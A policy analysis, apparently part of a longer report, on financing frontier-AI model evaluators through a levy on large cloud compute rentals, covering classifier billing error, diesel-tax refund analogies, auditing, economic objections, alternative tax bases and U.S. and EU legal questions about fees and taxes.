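If customers were billed automatically by a classifier with 95% accuracy, most of the bills could be wrong, because frontier training is a small share of large jobs. Suppose providers run 10,000 large jobs in a year, of which 200 are frontier training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would correctly bill 190 of the 200 training runs, but it would also bill 5% of the other 9,800 jobs, or 490. Only 28% of the 680 bills would be correct.

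The result depends on how rare frontier training is. If b is the share of jobs that are frontier training, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and e the share of other jobs that it flags by mistake, then

share of bills that are correct = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × e)

The next table keeps b at 2% and uses the error rates from the two newer studies that report false alarms. This overstates how well their methods would work here, because neither study involved separating frontier training from other AI training.

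| Error rates | Training runs caught, of 200 | Other jobs charged, of 9,800 | Correct bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right in both directions | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 198 | 300 | 40% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 192 | 98 | 66% |

Errors in identifying training runs probably aren't random. A simulation that resembles training on the first check will resemble it on the second, so checking each job twice would likely repeat the mistake. If the errors were random, a rule that charged a customer only after two independent flags would catch about 180 training runs and wrongly charge for about 25 other jobs.

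Job size is a better filter. Suppose only 400 of the 10,000 jobs use enough chips to train a frontier model, and 200 of these are frontier training. The same 95% classifier then catches 190 of the 200 and wrongly charges 10 others. That makes 95% of the bills correct, mostly because the provider counted chips first. The levy's threshold already filters jobs by chip count.

Mistakes would also do less harm under the levy than in reporting violations or enforcing a treaty. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high when providers report suspected violations to a regulator. Under a treaty that limits AI training, a false alarm could start a diplomatic dispute. Under the levy, a customer wrongly charged on $2 million of rent would lose $10,000, which the government could refund.

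### How the United States taxes diesel

One way to avoid classifying rentals, borrowed from tax law, is to charge the levy on every large rental and refund customers who prove theirs is exempt. The United States taxes diesel in roughly this way. The federal tax of 24.4 cents a gallon mainly pays for roads, but farmers burn the same fuel in tractors and builders burn it in generators, and nobody can tell from the fuel which engine it will end up in.

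A farmer who buys taxed diesel and burns it in a tractor can claim the tax back from the IRS, about $1,200 for 5,000 gallons. The farmer has to keep records that support the claim. In some cases, the seller can make the claim instead. Under the federal regulations listed by CustomsMobile, a registered vendor can do this when it sells to a state government. The government buyer signs a certificate about how it will use the fuel and pays a price without the tax.

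Buyers can also avoid the tax from the start by choosing dyed diesel. According to *State and Federal Excise Tax Refunds on Clear Diesel* (2019), the dye is the only real difference between dyed and clear diesel, and using dyed diesel on public roads is illegal. An inspector can check a truck by sampling its tank. A driver caught with dyed fuel owes $1,000 or $10 a gallon, whichever is more. The $10 rate is about 41 times the tax.

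The economists Justin Marion and Erich Muehlegger found that after the federal government began requiring the dye in 1993, sales of taxed diesel rose by 26%, while sales of untaxed heating oil, which is nearly the same product, fell by a similar amount. This suggests that about a fifth of the fuel that should have been taxed went untaxed before the change. Accelerator-hours can't be dyed, so a compute levy would resemble the older system, which relied on paperwork. The levy would, however, have perhaps a few dozen claimants to check, compared with a whole country's truckers and fuel dealers.

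### Refunds for compute

Suppose a drug company spends $160 million a year on accelerators, including $100 million on conventional simulations of molecules. The provider charges 0.5% on spending above the $100 million threshold, or $300,000. At the end of the year, the company sends the tax authority its contracts, job records and a project description, and asks for a refund.

The law has to specify whether the authority subtracts exempt spending before applying the threshold. Suppose a company spends $160 million on cloud computing, $100 million of it exempt, and pays a $300,000 levy. If the authority subtracts the exempt spending first, the remaining $60 million is below the threshold and the company gets the full $300,000 back. If the authority instead refunds the exempt share of the levy, the company gets back $187,500. Subtracting first seems fairer, because a company that spent only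 $60 million on AI would have owed nothing.

At 6% interest, waiting six months for a $300,000 refund costs the company only $9,000. The authority could issue exemption certificates in advance to public weather services and others whose work rarely changes, so that the provider never charges them the levy.

The law could handle mixed use more easily by adopting a rule used for diesel. A truck's refrigeration unit may run on dyed fuel as long as that fuel is in a separate tank, unconnected to the one that powers the vehicle, according to an IRS leaflet (2012). Similarly, a customer could claim a refund only for accelerators that it reserved separately and used solely for exempt work. If it ran simulations and trained models on the same chips, even at different times, it would pay the levy on all of them. Some customers would lose a refund that they deserved in principle, but nobody would have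 to reconstruct what each chip was used for at a given time.

The law also has to name who receives the refund. In 2025, Congress created a refund for companies that pay the tax on clear diesel and later dye the fuel for exempt use, but it didn't provide a specific fund to pay the claims. Weaver's *IRS Issues Guidance on Dyed Fuel Tax Refunds* explains that the IRS therefore has to use its general refund money, which can go only to whoever originally paid the tax. A company that bought the fuel with the tax already in the price can't claim. Under the levy, the provider sends in the money but the customer is liable for it, so the refund could go to the provider if the law doesn't name the customer.

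The simplest rule would exempt only work that doesn't involve AI, such as conventional simulation and rendering, and a short list of public bodies. The authority would then never have to decide whether a job was fine-tuning a model, generating synthetic data or running a chatbot, because all three would be taxable. The levy would also still cover the growing share of compute that developers spend on running their models. The drawback is that a bank that spends more than $100 million a year running other companies' models would have to pay, although it does benefit if someone has tested those models.

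### Who would audit the claims

IRS fuel compliance officers and agents enforce the rules on dyed diesel, and companies can appeal the penalties within the agency, according to the IRS (2023) manual. An officer can take a sample of fuel, but a computing job leaves nothing to sample once it ends. The law would therefore have to make providers keep the power, utilization and traffic records of any rental for which a customer claims a refund, perhaps for three years.

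Classifiers would be most useful for choosing which customers to audit. Suppose the authority receives 100 claims a year, of which 5 are false, and runs a 95% classifier on the stored records. It would flag nearly all the false claims and about 5 honest ones. Auditing those 10 customers would uncover almost all the fraud, whereas 10 random audits a year would find one false claim every two years on average. An honest customer flagged by mistake would be audited, but could show an inspector its code or its results, such as the finished film if it were a film studio.

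The penalty should depend on how often the authority catches a false claim. If it catches a share q of them, and takes back the levy plus a penalty of m times the levy, cheating stops paying when

m ≥ (1 − q) ÷ q

If the authority catches one false claim in four, the penalty has to be at least three times the levy to deter cheating. The diesel penalty of 41 times the tax would be enough even if inspectors caught only one cheat in 42, which makes sense for a fuel that millions of vehicles could burn. A penalty that large would be excessive for a few dozen large customers.

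Finding auditors who understand the records may be harder than setting the penalty. The IRS's excise staff know more about fuel than about accelerators. The evaluators have the right skills, but the levy would fund them, so they would gain from every refund the authority refused. Providers have the records and the engineers, but some own stakes in their customers. The best candidates may be the Energy Department's national laboratories, which run large scientific simulations on thousands of accelerators and know what such simulations look like. They could advise on the technical evidence and leave the decision to the IRS. Their own exemption should be settled in advance, since they might otherwise be claiming refunds themselves.

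## Whether compute is the right thing to tax

Refunds can spare film studios and weather services, but many economists would object to charging the remaining customers too. Their argument has three steps:

1. Compute is an input. Companies rent accelerators in order to make something else, such as a chatbot or a drug.
2. A well-designed tax system leaves inputs alone.
3. The state should therefore tax what consumers buy or what companies earn in profit.

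Hardly anyone spends $100 million a year on accelerators for personal use, so the first step is sound. The second step relies on a well-known theorem that holds only under certain conditions.

### Why economists leave inputs untaxed

Diamond and Mirrlees proved the theorem in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). They considered a government that can't raise money by charging each citizen a fixed sum, so it has to tax goods, which distorts what people buy. They showed that the government should still avoid distorting how firms produce. It can set any prices it wants consumers to face by taxing consumer goods, and everyone can be better off if firms waste nothing in production.

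Suppose a firm can do a job with $100 of rented compute or $103 of staff time. Without a tax, it rents the compute. A 5% tax raises the price of the compute to $105, so the firm uses staff instead. The state collects nothing, and the job now takes $3 more of the economy's resources. A tax on the finished product would raise money without changing the firm's method, because the firm would owe it either way.

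*Optimal Inefficient Production* lists the rules that economists have drawn from this theorem, including free trade, equal taxation of different industries and no taxes on goods that firms sell to each other.

The proof assumes that private firms compete and have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles the output. Such firms earn no profit beyond the normal return on their capital, which Diamond and Mirrlees call a critical assumption. The proof also assumes that the government has set its taxes on consumer goods at the best possible levels. The basic model leaves out harm to bystanders and the cost of collecting taxes.

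The AI industry meets few of these conditions. A handful of companies dominate the chip and cloud markets, and Nvidia's profits are far above a normal return. The United States has no general federal tax on consumption. According to *Production Efficiency and Private Shares* (2010), a proportional tax on sales between firms can be desirable where the state doesn't tax profits, although taxing profits would have the same effect. The United States taxes profits, but only at 21%. Jacquet and Lehmann also question the theorem, because policies toward AI and robots can change how income is distributed before taxes. That may justify a tax to protect wages, but it has little to do with a levy to pay evaluators.

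The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a compute levy is a mistake, but anyone who proposes one still has to justify it, because the waste in the example occurs whether or not the other conditions hold.

### "Taxing steel during the industrial revolution"

The most careful application to AI is Korinek and Lockwood's *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026). They classify a compute tax as a tax on capital, because companies can build more data centers if the return is good enough and will build fewer if the state taxes that return. As AI displaces workers, they would rely mainly on consumption taxes, and would tax compute only in a more distant future in which autonomous AI systems own and use up much of the economy's output. In their simple model of that future, the best tax on AI capital is about 4% a year, the rate at which people are usually thought to discount the future. Even then,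 they advise that compute taxes exempt AI development, the activity evaluators care about most.

*The future of tax policy*, a shorter article by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), compares a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The article discloses that Korinek sits unpaid on an Anthropic advisory council and that Anthropic had no input. Anthropic would be one of the largest payers of a levy. The argument is standard in public finance and doesn't depend on who makes it.

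The economist Brian Albrecht borrows the steel comparison in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) and adds that the right tax on compute might be negative. Companies that build and use a new general-purpose technology often benefit others who pay them nothing, for example by learning how to make it more cheaply. But Albrecht is wary of such claims because almost anyone can say that a favorite industry deserves a subsidy. Albrecht also objects that compute is too small a base to pay for a basic income. Korinek agrees that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money", though that is enough for evaluation.

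ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that a tax would hurt economic growth. ITIF, a Washington think tank, cites a forecast that American productivity will grow by 1.4% a year until 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s. It expects AI to help close that gap. It also expects a tax to slow adoption, especially by small firms, and send investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. These concerns depend heavily on the rate. The available figures show that rents for the B200 chip rose by more than 150% between the spring and late November, and companies kept renting them. A charge of 0.1% would be hard to notice. The threshold also exempts small firms, although they would pay indirectly when they buy AI services.

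Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the objection of Lautz and colleagues that a low tax on revenue can take a large share of profit. Michel takes a model data center with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin, or $33 million of profit. A 3% tax on revenue costs it $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80%, nothing is left. The general rule is

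share of profit taken = rate ÷ profit margin

At 0.1%, the same data center would owe $220,000, or 0.7% of its profit. Michel's figures also assume that the data center can't pass on any of the tax, whereas customers are liable for the levy. That moves the problem to customers, some of whom make no profit, but their models also need testing.

### What a small levy costs the economy

Economists call the waste that a tax causes its deadweight loss. In the example of the firm with a choice between compute and staff, a 5% tax changes the method for every job in which staff would cost between $100 and $105, and wastes up to $5 each time. At 0.1%, only jobs in which staff would cost between $100 and $100.10 are affected, and the waste is at most 10 cents. A lower rate thus means both fewer changes and less waste from each, so the loss shrinks with the square of the rate:

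loss = ½ × e × t² × S

Here *S* is taxable spending, *t* is the levy rate and *e* is the percentage by which customers cut their rentals when the price rises by 1%. The loss is the area of a triangle on a graph of supply and demand. The table assumes that taxable spending is $100 billion and that providers pass the full levy on to customers. It also assumes that *e* is 1, because there is no good estimate of it for compute. If *e* were 3, the losses would triple.

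| Rate | Revenue, before any fall in rentals | Deadweight loss | Loss per $100 raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | $50,000 | 5 cents |
| 0.5% | $500 million | $1.25 million | 25 cents |
| 5% | $5 billion | $125 million | $2.50 |

The rate in the last row is 50 times the rate in the first, but the loss is 2,500 times as large. For comparison, the White House budget office for decades told agencies to assume that each extra $100 of general taxation costs the economy another $25. Existing taxes are high, so raising them slightly does far more damage than introducing a tiny new one.

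The triangle leaves something out, though. It assumes that the rent for compute equals what the compute costs society to provide and what it is worth to everyone who benefits. If Albrecht's spillovers are real, each dollar of compute that the levy discourages also costs other people some benefit, *b*. Market power has a similar effect, because customers already rent too little when chips sell for far more than they cost to make. The formula becomes

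loss = e × t × S × (t ÷ 2 + b)

If *b* is 20 cents per dollar of compute, the loss at 0.1% is about $20 million, or $20 per $100 raised, rather than $50,000. That is close to the cost of ordinary taxes, so the claim that a small levy costs almost nothing depends on *b* being small. But *b* is negative if compute does more uncompensated harm than good, for example by raising the neighbors' electricity bills or speeding up the development of dangerous models. The levy would then bring a gain even before the evaluators spent any money.

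At a rate of 0.1%, the fixed cost of running the levy is a better practical objection than the deadweight loss. The illustrative cost of checking 1,000 cloud customers was $5 million a year, 100 times the $50,000 loss in the table.

### Customers who never train a frontier model

Korinek and Lockwood's argument is about raising revenue for general spending. In a footnote, they set aside taxes that steer behavior or make AI companies pay for the risks they create, and they list taxing harm to others among the established principles of good taxation. The levy is closer to charging an industry for its own supervision than to taxing harm, since 0.1% is too little to discourage anything and the rate doesn't come from an estimate of the harm. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) treat paying for oversight as a purpose separate from discouraging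 harm or redistributing income. They argue that the rate of a tax for oversight needn't match the harm and should be only as high as that purpose requires.

If a frontier model needs testing, the test is part of the cost of making it. Charging the developer corrects a price that was too low, much as a chemical plant should pay for its own safety inspections. This argument justifies a compute levy only to the extent that those who pay the levy make the tests necessary, and most companies that rent accelerators never train a frontier model.

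A high threshold largely solves the financial side of this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed to spend roughly $120 billion a year on computing. If all of that is taxable and other customers spend $30 billion above their thresholds (an invented figure), a rate of 0.067% would raise $100 million, of which the other customers would pay $20 million. A bank that rents $160 million of compute to run models that evaluators have tested would owe $40,000.

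The reply fails for a company that trains its own modest model to detect fraud. Such a company creates no need for the tests and gains little from them, so the levy is an ordinary tax on an input, defensible only because it is small. Lowering the threshold to raise more money would extend the levy to many such companies and strengthen the economists' objection.

Even among frontier developers, compute use is only loosely related to the cost of evaluating models. Testing a model costs about the same whether a million people use it or a billion, but serving a billion people takes far more compute. A developer with a popular chatbot would therefore pay much more than one that trained an equally dangerous model and kept it for its own use.

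### From chip to chatbot

A tax cascades when one company includes it in its price and so raises the costs of the next company in the chain. For example, an app that charges $20 a month might spend $4 of that on tokens from a frontier developer, which spends $2 on rented compute. A 0.5% levy on the compute would be one cent. If each company raises its price only by its extra cost, the subscriber would pay one cent more a month. With a 5% levy, the subscriber would pay ten cents more.

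But companies sometimes set prices as a fixed multiple of their costs. Here the developer charges twice what it pays for compute, so the one-cent levy adds two cents to the price of tokens. The app charges five times what it pays for tokens, so its price rises by ten cents, though the state still receives only one. Ten cents is 0.5% of $20, the most a single charge can add to the price with these fixed markups.

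If the state instead charged 0.5% on each of the chips, the rent, the tokens and the subscription, the price could rise by 2%. At 5% per stage, it could rise by almost 22%. Albrecht warns in Economic Forces that a compute tax compounds like a 10% tariff on car parts, which can become a 30% tax on the finished car. The arithmetic works if parts cross the border three times and are taxed each time, since three charges of 10% compound to 33%. A levy that applies once, with an exemption for resale, wouldn't compound this way.

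Cascading also favors companies that handle every stage themselves, as in the earlier example of a chain of resellers. The larger risk is that different governments tax the same chain at different points. A developer that rents chips in Virginia could bear the levy, part of the state's electricity tax, and Senator Wyden's excise if Congress passes it.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend avoiding tax cascades by taxing only what final consumers buy and exempting sales to businesses. That exemption would remove almost all of this levy's base, because its payers are businesses. Albrecht points out that a compute tax with that exemption is just a sales tax on AI services.

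It is unknown how much of the levy would be passed on to consumers. Irwin and colleagues list the pass-through and deadweight loss of AI taxes among the open questions for researchers, and suggest simulating the economy with many interacting software agents.

### Compute prices and safety spending

One might hope that dearer compute would make AI safer by slowing the race, or fear that it would lead developers to economize on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this choice. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between improving performance and improving safety:

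performance: p = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety: s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and *s* is its odds of not causing a disaster. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

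When the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if, and only if,

θ > α ÷ β

The reason is that multiplying both uses of compute by *c* multiplies *s* by *c* to the power (α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. If developers then halve both uses of compute when θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19%, because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. When θ is 0.5, the odds worsen by 16%, because the cut in safety work outweighs the benefit of weaker systems.

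A levy would change compute use far less than that. If a 0.5% levy reduced both uses by 0.5%, the odds would change by about an eighth of a percent, for example from 9:1 to about 9.01:1. In this model, a small levy's effect on prices is therefore no reason to favor or oppose it.

In the model, a huge subsidy for only one developer's compute makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can increase the danger. A levy that exempted Google's own chips would amount to a very small subsidy of this kind.

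The model makes strong assumptions: compute is the only input, developers each make one choice at the same time, they know everything about each other, and nobody enters or leaves the race. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they checked their claims by computer for many combinations of parameter values. Their evidence on how safety improves with compute comes from a few early language-model experiments, which aren't enough to tell which side of the line the industry is on.

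The model also has no independent evaluator, so it can't show the effect of spending the levy's proceeds. In other modeling of AI races that Jensen and colleagues cite, revealing developers' capabilities reduces risk unless the race is extremely competitive and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two rivals to keep to a slower pace. Evaluators who reveal what models can do might therefore affect safety much more than the change in the price of compute would.

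### Other places to collect the money

Faivre and Cen's survey describes a tax on purchased data-center compute, which is nearly the same base as the levy's. The data-center operator could remit the tax, and they suggest it as a way to make AI companies pay for the strain on power and water supplies. They think its main weakness is that companies could avoid it by building their own data centers. They also describe taxes on tokens, electricity, water, payrolls and unusually high profits, but don't choose among them because the best choice depends on what the tax is for.

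For paying evaluators, the main alternatives compare as follows. The numbers of payers are rough guesses.

| Where the state collects | Payers | Fit with frontier development | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or import of chips | About 10 | Fair | Install the chips abroad |
| Rented compute | About 20 providers | Good above a high threshold | Own the chips |
| Electricity | Hundreds of data centers | Poor | Move to another state |
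| Tokens | Dozens to thousands of sellers | Misses training | Run the model privately |
| Developers | 5 to 20 | Best | Dispute the definition |

Like the use tax on chips, a charge on all chip sales would have few payers and would cover companies that run their own data centers. If Nvidia and its competitors sold three million accelerators a year at $50,000 each, a charge of 0.067% would raise $100 million. An import charge could be collected at the border, since most of these chips come from Taiwan, but it would miss chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia.

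Korinek and Lockwood are more favorable to taxing chip makers than to taxing compute, as long as the tax falls on monopoly profits, because a company would still make the chips if it earned less on them. A charge on sales only approximates such a tax. In the simplest case, with constant costs and linear demand, a monopolist passes half the charge on to its customers.

Virginia has shown that a state can charge AI companies by taxing the electricity data centers use. Its tax, which lawmakers approved in a special session in June 2026, is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and raises at most $600 million a year for two years, according to TaxProf Blog. Data centers would reach that cap at an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts, enough to run about four million accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each. The tax also covers electricity that data centers generate themselves, so companies can't avoid it by installing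 gas turbines.

For one accelerator, the excise comes to 1.65 cents an hour, or 0.45% of the spring rental price of a B200. The excise is about the size of the illustrative levy, as is the charge in Representative Salinas's federal bill. The cap alone is six times what the evaluators would need. A national charge could be far lower. American data centers used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so a charge at a twentieth of Virginia's rate would raise nearly $100 million.

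Virginia's bargain only partly contradicts the advice to leave inputs untaxed, because the state kept its sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment. The exemption runs until 2035 and costs roughly three times what the excise can raise. The excise uses electricity as a proxy for the burdens that data centers impose on others. This proxy works reasonably well for power-grid problems but poorly for evaluation, because the rate is the same whatever the computing is for. The charge per calculation also falls as chips become more efficient.

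Irwin and colleagues rate taxes on computing operations and on tokens as equally easy to audit, but they consider a tax on operations a high risk to innovation and a tax on tokens a low one. Their audit rating for tokens is too favorable, because token counts are hard to check. They argue that tokens track economic value better than operations do. In their example, a developer finds a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half as many operations. Its tax on operations would halve, although the tokens would replace just as much human work.

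A levy for AI evaluation has a different purpose from a tax meant to make up for lost wages. Evaluators care about what a model can do, and governments already use the number of operations in training as a rough measure of that. Compute is still an imperfect base for the levy, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less of it, which reduces the levy but not the need for tests. But a tax on tokens would miss training altogether, and a developer that used its best model only inside the company would sell no tokens and pay nothing.

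**Developers.** Charging frontier developers directly would fit the levy's purpose best. If $100 million were divided in proportion to Epoch AI's estimates of computing use at the end of 2025, OpenAI would pay $28 million, Google DeepMind $26 million, Anthropic $19 million, Meta $16 million and SpaceXAI $10 million. It wouldn't matter who owned the chips, and no bank or drug company would need a refund. The state could also charge a fixed fee for each model it tests, which would follow the cost of testing without changing the price of compute. A fee of $5 million per model would be trivial for Google but might deter a new competitor.

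The difficulty is deciding who counts as a frontier developer. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model should count, and warn that firms will restructure to stay just below any cutoff based on a model's size. They also suggest holding companies to their own marketing, so that a firm that advertises an AI product can't tell the tax authority it doesn't make one. California law already defines frontier models, using a threshold of 10^26 training operations. A developer could still underreport its training operations, and the tax authority would need the cloud providers' usage records to catch it.

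## Fee or tax, and how the money reaches evaluators

A fee pays for something the government does for the payer, such as issuing a passport, or covers the cost of regulating the payer. If the state charged a developer $5 million for each model the state tested, the charge would be a fee. A tax pays for things that benefit the public at large. Whether an agency could introduce a compute levy without Congress, and how much a state could do on its own, depends partly on whether the levy is a fee or a tax.

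### Why the levy is probably a tax

The usual American test for telling a fee from a tax comes from a 1974 case about cable television, which the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) discusses. Under that test, a charge is a fee if it buys the payer a benefit that the rest of society doesn't share. The three dissenting justices in 2025 would also ask whether the charge covers a cost that the payer causes, such as the cost of supervising a bank.

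The levy does badly on the 1974 test because everyone benefits if testers discover that a model can help someone build a weapon, while the developer may not welcome the finding. The result of the dissenters' test depends on who pays. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic and OpenAI would supply about $80 million of a $100 million levy, and their models are among those that need testing. The other $20 million would come from customers such as banks, and evaluators will never test most of them.

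Even for developers, a levy set as a percentage of compute rent has little to do with what the tests cost. In 1998 the Supreme Court considered a charge with the same weakness, a federal charge of 0.125% of cargo value that paid for harbor maintenance. The justices unanimously held that it was a tax, and so unconstitutional for exports, because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses the harbor.

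Collecting the levy through cloud providers makes it look even less like a fee. A fee payer normally deals with the agency that serves or regulates it. Here the customer pays the cloud provider, the provider pays the IRS, and the evaluator that eventually receives the money may not know who the customer is.

If the levy is a tax, an agency can't create it alone. A 1952 law lets federal agencies charge for things of value they provide, but a 1974 court decision limited those charges to the payer's own benefit. The Commerce Department could perhaps bill a developer for a test the developer had asked for, but it couldn't make a bank contribute. Unless another law provides otherwise, agencies have to hand such fees to the Treasury, so the money might not reach the testers.

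Congress would therefore have to pass a law, and the bill could start in either chamber. Bills to raise general revenue must start in the House of Representatives, but the Supreme Court held in 1990 that this rule doesn't apply to a charge that funds a particular program created by the same law.

### The charge on American phone bills

However, Congress wouldn't have to set the rate. The Supreme Court settled this in June 2025 when it ruled on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet connections.

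Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates the share of revenue that telephone carriers pay into the fund:

rate = the fund's expected costs ÷ the carriers' expected revenue

If the programs will cost 25% of all the carriers' revenue, a carrier expecting $100 million pays $25 million. The carriers owe the money, but they may recover it from their customers. According to tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor* (2025), the line on a customer's bill can't exceed the official rate. That rate is 42% for the last quarter of 2026, according to Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4* (2026), so a carrier may add up to $4.20 to a customer's $10 of interstate charges. A compute levy would look similar on the bill, but the customer would owe it.

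The nonprofit Consumers' Research, a carrier and several consumers challenged the 25.2% rate for early 2022. They argued that the contributions were taxes, and that Congress can't let an agency raise taxes without a fixed rate, a cap or something equivalent. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 6–3, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan.

Kagan applied the ordinary test for handing power to an agency, which requires Congress to make clear what policy the agency should pursue and where its authority ends. The Court had refused in 1928 and 1989 to apply a stricter test to taxes, so it didn't matter whether the contributions were taxes or fees. Kagan called that distinction "a morass" and gave the example of deposit insurance, which benefits the banks that pay for it, their depositors and everyone who depends on a stable banking system.

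Kagan also wrote that requiring a number would protect nobody, because Congress could satisfy the rule by allowing the FCC to collect anything up to $5 trillion. The law directs the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for its programs, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum. An amount far larger than the programs need would not fit the ordinary meaning of "sufficient".

That limit works only if the law also specifies what the money is for. This law names the beneficiaries and restricts subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already common in American homes.

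A law creating a compute levy could use the same wording and tell an agency to collect what is sufficient to test frontier models. The law would need to define those models, list the dangers to test for and say who may receive the money. "Sufficient to make AI safe" would be much riskier, since no amount of spending would obviously be too much. Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, would have required a tax to have a rate or perhaps a cap. A maximum of, say, 0.5% would barely reduce evaluators' funding and would protect the levy if the Court later adopted that view.

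The decision also means that cloud providers could supply the figures behind a levy rate, but an agency would have to set the rate. The FCC relies on a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), to bill the carriers and forecast the fund's costs. The Court accepted this because the FCC can revise the forecasts and makes the final decision. In 1936, by contrast, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for their competitors.

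USAC has since lost in court for a different reason. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) that the FCC had broken a federal law on government corporations by setting up USAC without specific permission from Congress. The court canceled the rate for the last quarter of 2025. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, point out that the ruling directly affects only that rate, although its reasoning threatens a company that has run the fund for nearly 30 years. Consumer groups plan to challenge the ruling, according to Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (2026). If Congress wants a new corporation to distribute a compute levy, it should create that corporation in the law itself. An agency that gave grants to existing evaluators would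 avoid the problem.

### What a state could charge

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016, restricts states and cities but not the federal government. States can't tax internet access, but they can tax things sold over the internet, including cloud services, as long as the tax doesn't discriminate against online sales and they credit another state's tax on the same sale.

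A state would probably face a lawsuit if it imposed a levy on accelerators rented over a network but not on the same machines rented and delivered to the customer's building. Chicago's tax is easier to defend because it covers rented property generally. The safest state levy would apply to accelerators however customers access them.

The act doesn't count a fee for a specific privilege, service or benefit as a tax. It therefore wouldn't stop California from charging a developer for testing its model, but the state would struggle to describe a percentage of a bank's cloud bill as such a fee.

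### Europe's fee for supervising platforms

The European Union already makes technology companies pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, the European Commission oversees platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, and charges them an annual fee in proportion to their number of users. The Commission added ChatGPT to the services it oversees under the Act in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

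OpenAI may nevertheless owe nothing, because the law caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, and that cap is zero for a company that makes no profit. A levy on compute should not copy this cap, because the cap would exempt some of the largest developers.

On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had estimated each service's users with a common method that relied on data from outside companies, and it had attached that method to the individual bills. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court accepted that the Commission could use a common method. But the court ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a form of regulation that the European Parliament or the member governments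 can block.

The companies didn't get their money back. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the General Court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

Both judgments were still under appeal at the end of March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), so the 12 months had not begun. Eleven cases about the fees were pending, including those two, brought by companies including Google, Amazon and Zalando. Every provider had nevertheless paid its latest bill on time, for a total of €54.8 million.

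In a compute levy, the official TPP ratings and the rules for counting accelerator-hours would play the role of the user count. Even a small change to them could shift millions of dollars between developers, and every payer would have a reason to sue if the method first appeared on the bill. The law should therefore say who adopts the ratings and rules, and by what procedure.

### Three routes to the evaluators

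Whether the levy reaches evaluators depends on where the law directs the money. The law could put it in the general budget, reserve it in a trust fund, or send it directly to a separate body.

| Route | Who could cut the money | Who could steer it |
|---|---|---|
| General budget | Congress, every year | Congress and the department in charge of testing |
| Trust fund | Congress, by limiting withdrawals or changing the law | The agency that awards the money |
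| Separate body | Congress, by changing the law, or the body's own leaders | The body's board and whoever appoints it |

If the levy goes into the general budget, its revenue doesn't determine how much evaluators receive. With $100 million from the levy, Congress could give evaluators $10 million and spend the rest on health care. It could also give them more than the levy raised, which would be useful after a serious incident. Elected politicians would decide how much testing the country needs, which many people would prefer. But evaluators would have to defend their budget every year against the developers' lobbyists.

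A trust fund reserves money for a particular purpose, a practice known as earmarking, but often doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend it. The harbor charge from the 1998 case still applies to imports and goes into a trust fund for dredging. For years Congress released less than the charge brought in, and about $9 billion had accumulated by 2020. The unspent money made the federal deficit look smaller.

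Slow hiring can also leave money unspent. The Digital Services Act reserves the EU's fees for supervision, which the European Commission forecast would cost €58.2 million in 2025. The Commission spent €42.6 million, and about half of the underspend was in staff costs, because recruits arrived later than planned. The €15.7 million surplus will count toward the costs of 2027. A new AI evaluator would probably also struggle to hire on time, since developers compete for the same people and pay them more. The law should let it carry unspent money over from year to year.

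A separate body can receive the levy without an annual vote. The Supreme Court mentions several financial regulators that are already funded this way. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, charges the regional Reserve Banks enough to cover its expected expenses.

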